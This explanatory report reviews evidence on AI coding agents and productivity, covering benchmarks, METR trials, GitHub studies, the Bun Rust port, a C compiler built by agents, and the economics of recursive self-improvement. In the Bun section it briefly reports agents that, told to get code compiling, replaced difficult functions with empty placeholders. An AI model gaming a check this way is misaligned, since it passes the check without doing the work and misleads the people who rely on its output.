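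In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used separate calls to a language model for each move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and let several calls vote on the move. Their system solved a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. This worked because the same short rule determines every move, and each call needs only the current position of the disks. The solution therefore contains very little design information despite its length.

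Apple's own results show that a longer task is not always more complex. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed a river crossing puzzle that takes 11. Part of the difference may be that the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so models had probably seen far more solutions to it.

### Building on one's own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test how well AI systems work with the results of their own earlier design decisions, which puzzles and typical METR tasks don't require. An agent writes a program to meet a short specification, then has to extend its own code each time the specification changes. The benchmark has 20 such problems, with 93 stages in total. The specifications describe what the program must do but leave its internal structure to the agent, so a careless choice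 at an early stage can make later stages much harder.

None of the 11 models tested completed a whole problem, and the best passed about 17 percent of the stages. The agents' code usually got worse as they went on, because they repeated more of it and kept adding logic to functions that were already complicated. Human programmers do this too, as Lehman's law of increasing complexity describes, but the agents' code was wordier than the human-written projects used for comparison.

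The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. A low score could also mean that the hidden tests were strict about details. The decline within each run is stronger evidence, because it compares an agent's later code with its own earlier code. Someone who judged the agents only by their first versions would overestimate how large a system they could build. When the researchers told the agents to write cleaner code, the first version improved, but the code still deteriorated after that.

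## AI in real engineering work

An engineer who works with an agent can clean up its code or throw it away, so tests of agents working alone can't measure how much faster people build things with AI's help. Researchers have studied that question directly.

### Two trials with experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR. It went like this:

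1. Sixteen developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, from open-source projects they already worked on. The projects had 1.1 million lines of code on average, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for that task.
4. They did the work and recorded their hours, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

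The developers worked on 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

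A job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, though the developers believed it had taken 48. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in time is 2 to 39 percent, so the slowdown could have been very small.

AI had difficulty helping in these conditions because the developers knew their code extremely well, their projects had strict standards, and only 44 percent of them had used Cursor before. The result is therefore a poor guide to what beginners gain or what later models can do. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is more worrying, because many claims about AI and productivity are based on such estimates.

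METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable.

The study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruiting harder. Of the developers surveyed, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

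This kind of selection can hide most of an effect. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 5 percent on seven of ten tasks and by 50 percent on the other three, and all ten would take equally long without AI. AI then cuts the total time by 18.5 percent, but if developers submit only the first seven tasks, the trial measures 5 percent.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. Developers' reluctance to give up AI is some evidence that it helps them, but the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping.

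### From code to finished products

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI was writing 29 percent of Python functions in the United States by 2025. Because use is so widespread, researchers can follow far more people than any trial could recruit, though without random assignment.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes for the main program, usually reviewed by a colleague before they go in. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

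Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and with coworkers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 14 and 18 percent. Neither result is significant at the usual 5 percent level, but the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

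If pull requests measured productivity, a 1.46-fold gain would equal a little over three years of progress at Kurzweil's six-year doubling time. The company reached that gain within a year of announcing its goal. However, it paid for unlimited use of the best tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

The age of the code also mattered. Output rose by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. The difference is still consistent with Lanier's complaint that old code makes every addition harder, and most of the world's important software is old.

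Reviewers had trouble keeping up. Each had twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But this measure misses bugs that nobody has found and code that works today but will be very hard to maintain.

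*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures what happens at each stage between a pull request and a product. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and compares each with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. The estimates below are for developers who adopted all three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work unsupervised.

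| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

With AI, these developers wrote seventeen times as much code but released only 30 percent more software, so counting lines of code would greatly overstate their progress. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four.

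They explain the pattern by weak links. Each stage combines what the previous one produced with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, that gives:

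> finished output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises finished output by 21 percent. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent, because people still have to review the code, put it together and decide whether it is ready. Doubling both the code and the human effort doubles output. Brooks's limit on better tools has the same form, but this estimate comes from data on real projects.

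The gap suggests that much of the difficulty of building software lies in deciding what to build, checking it and making the parts work together. It could also arise because releases lag behind code by months, or because some developers are writing small programs for themselves that they never meant to release. The data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

The limit isn't permanent either, because it depends on people doing the later stages. It would loosen if AI could do those stages well enough that nobody had to check its work. At He and colleagues' company, automated tools already do more of the reviewing than people do.

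### Two large programs

Averages over thousands of developers can hide what a few people with many agents can build. The most striking case is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been crashing it. He used a pre-release model from Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs him. The work went as follows:

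1. Sumner spent three hours working out with the model how to translate each pattern in the old code, and had it write the rules down. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the new version and two others, which saw only the changes, looked for faults.
3. Reorganizing the new code into about a hundred packages exposed some 16,000 compiler errors. About 64 agents fixed them in parallel.
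4. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and repaired the code until every test passed on six platforms.

Early on, agents sharing a folder ran commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, agents told to get the code to compile replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed both problems and changed the instructions each time.

The second case is a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he set 16 agents to write one from scratch that could compile the Linux kernel. He wrote none of the compiler but had to design the tests and feedback that kept the agents on course, so the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate.

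| | Bun | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig, translated | about 100,000 new lines of Rust |
| Effort by agents | 11 days, up to 64 at a time | nearly 2,000 sessions, 16 agents |
| Computing cost | about $165,000 | about $20,000 |
| Human input | translation rules, daily monitoring, changes to instructions | tests, working environment, feedback |
| What already existed | the whole program and tests with over a million checks | the definition of C, other compilers, programs to compile |
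| Evidence of quality | all tests pass, and a widely used product runs on it | compiles Linux for three types of processor |
| Source | Sumner | Carlini |

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. That estimate may be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take two years because the original program keeps changing.

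The size of this gain depends on how it is measured. Three engineers work about 750 days in a year, so if Sumner worked all 11 days himself, he cut the human time by a factor of nearly 70. That is six doublings, or 36 years of progress at Kurzweil's rate. The gain in money is less than two doublings. If each engineer would have cost $200,000, the port cost slightly more than a quarter as much as doing it by hand, excluding Sumner's own time. Human time is the better measure if skilled people are scarce, and money is better if computing power is scarce.

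Some evidence of the translation's quality comes from outside the company. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, examined his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found signs that it contained the new Bun. Sumner says the tool starts 10 percent faster on Linux and that otherwise barely anyone noticed the change. Nobody has published an independent comparison of defects in the two versions.

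The compiler is less finished. *Link* (2026), a blog post about the project, notes that the compiler can also compile the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis, but lacks a 16-bit compiler for x86 processors and has limitations that Carlini couldn't fix. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison's summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner concluded that AI is automating rewrites and translation, which makes design and the long-term care of software more important.

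### Translating a design and creating one

Bun has more than half a million lines, but the port required very little new design information, because anyone who has the old program can describe the new one with translation rules and a list of exceptions. Sumner spent a year building the original design alone, and it then grew for about four years. The compiler is closer to original work, because its agents had no earlier version to translate. Still, people have written C compilers for half a century, and the language's definition specifies what a correct one must do.

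The existing tests mattered at least as much as the existing design. No one can carefully read a million changed lines in 11 days, so Sumner relied on the tests, and on agents checking one another, for the review work that had overwhelmed people at He and colleagues' company. Developers of a new product have no such tests, and writing them means deciding what the product should do in every situation. The agents in SlopCodeBench, which had to build on their own earlier design decisions, did far worse than the ones that ported Bun.

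The work was also unusually easy to divide. Most files could be translated separately, and connections between them caused trouble mainly when the agents tried to compile everything together. The compiler could then list each error and the file it was in. Engineers building a new aircraft have nothing as convenient, because they discover many of the connections between its parts only by testing the finished machine.

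These cases are strong evidence that one kind of engineering has become much faster, but weak evidence about the rest. That kind still matters, because companies spend a great deal of money maintaining old systems that are risky to replace. If translating code becomes easy, engineers can abandon a poor early choice of language or structure, and old code may slow progress less than Lanier feared.

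### What the laboratories report

AI companies, which use AI to build AI, have the most experience of building complex systems with it. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before its coding tool appeared, and each person produces eight times as much code as before.

Both measure code, and Demirer and colleagues' results show that such measures can be a poor guide to finished work. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers also estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. If they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5, as developers did in the first METR trial, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold. METR's outside assessment found that capabilities on Anthropic's index had recently grown 1.9 times as fast as before.

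The amount of code grew eightfold, estimated productivity fourfold and the pace of progress less than twofold. These gains shrink from one measure to the next, much like the GitHub numbers. The three figures cover different periods, so the comparison is loose. The last figure also includes the effects of all other changes at the company, such as more staff and computing power.

Anthropic compared the choices of its researchers with those of its models at decision points in real AI research. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth suggests that OpenAI finds the models useful, but it is a poor measure of how much they contribute to its research.

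METR ran a more controlled test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, people had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each further 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models the already optimized program and up to $10,000 each to improve it, but they have made only small contributions so far. Most of the human hours had gone into ideas that didn't work, which may be why the remaining improvements are so expensive for both people and AI models.

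### When progress feeds on itself

If AI speeds up AI research even a little, better AI will lead to faster research, which will lead to better AI. Whether this process runs away or dies out depends on how strong each step is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration. That means progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing. They measure capability in points on Epoch's index and multiply three quantities:

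> return to research × extra research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which training becomes more efficient when research effort rises by 1 percent. They estimate it at 1, because both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year. The last quantity is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds around 7 points:

> 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1

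The computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add another 9 or 10 points. The total of 16 or 17 points a year is close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch has observed.

The condition then requires one extra point to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. To see what actually happened, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of engineers in early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI. If Anthropic's engineers had since become four times as productive:

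> 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9 percent per point, below the threshold. Reaching 15 percent would have required about a ninefold gain.

Feedback below the threshold still amplifies gains. Suppose a developer gains one point of capability by buying more computers. Research effort rises by 9 percent, efficiency rises with it, and capability increases by another 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59 points. Those 0.59 points bring about 0.35 more, and so on, for a total gain of about 2.4 points. At 15 percent, each point would bring another whole point, and the total would grow without limit. In Naam's example, the feedback dies out because the designer's reach grows only with the square root of its ability.

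| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Total from one bought point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 1.2 points |
| 2-fold | 4.4% | 1.4 points |
| 4-fold | 9.1% | 2.4 points |

The first two rows use the range technical workers reported in a METR survey, and the last uses the Anthropic figure. All of these figures are people's estimates of their own productivity.

The threshold itself is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient, and each implies a different return to research. If effort still triples every year:

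| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9 percent gain would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that estimate doesn't fit the rest of the calculation very well. It implies that efficiency alone adds 15 points a year. Growth in computing power would bring the total to about 25, far more than Epoch has seen.

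Even above the threshold, acceleration might not last. More researchers, human or artificial, may need more computing power for experiments, and some new methods may help only in larger training runs. A program that already uses its processors at half their maximum speed can become at most twice as fast by using them more fully. AI could also become excellent at improving benchmark scores without getting much better at the less clearly defined work that most businesses need. AI research would then accelerate without speeding up the rest of engineering.

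Revenue creates another feedback loop. Better models earn more money, which buys more chips and data, which produce better models. This happens even if AI contributes nothing to research, but it is slower because companies have to build data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better models on research the most uncertain part of the calculation. That effect is probably growing, because an assistant that can finish whole experiments saves far more time than one that completes lines of code.

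### Why a steady past rate would not be enough

Engineers have long used their products to make better products. They write new compilers with the help of existing ones and design new chips on computers that run on older chips. Past rates of progress already include this feedback, and a forecast that progress will continue at the same rate assumes that the feedback will stay as strong. If AI makes it stronger, advances will arrive earlier than forecast, even if the historical figures are correct.

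The early stages of such a change are hard to see. Suppose that the first doubling takes six years and that each later one is 10 percent shorter, 10 percent longer or the same length:

| | First two doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Each 10% shorter | 11.4 years | 39 years |
| Constant | 12 years | 60 years |
| Each 10% longer | 12.6 years | 96 years |

After two doublings, the three cases differ by about a year, which is less than the error in any of the engineering records. After ten, they differ by more than half a century. In the shortening case, any number of doublings would fit into 60 years, but something would stop a real system before then.

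Growing difficulty lengthens doubling times and feedback shortens them, so a steady past rate may only mean that the two have been in balance. To tell whether the balance is shifting, a forecaster needs to know how much each new model contributes to the work of the people building the next one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories measure this with randomized trials on their own staff. They also ask laboratories to publish the share of their research budgets spent on running AI models, on which they found no data.
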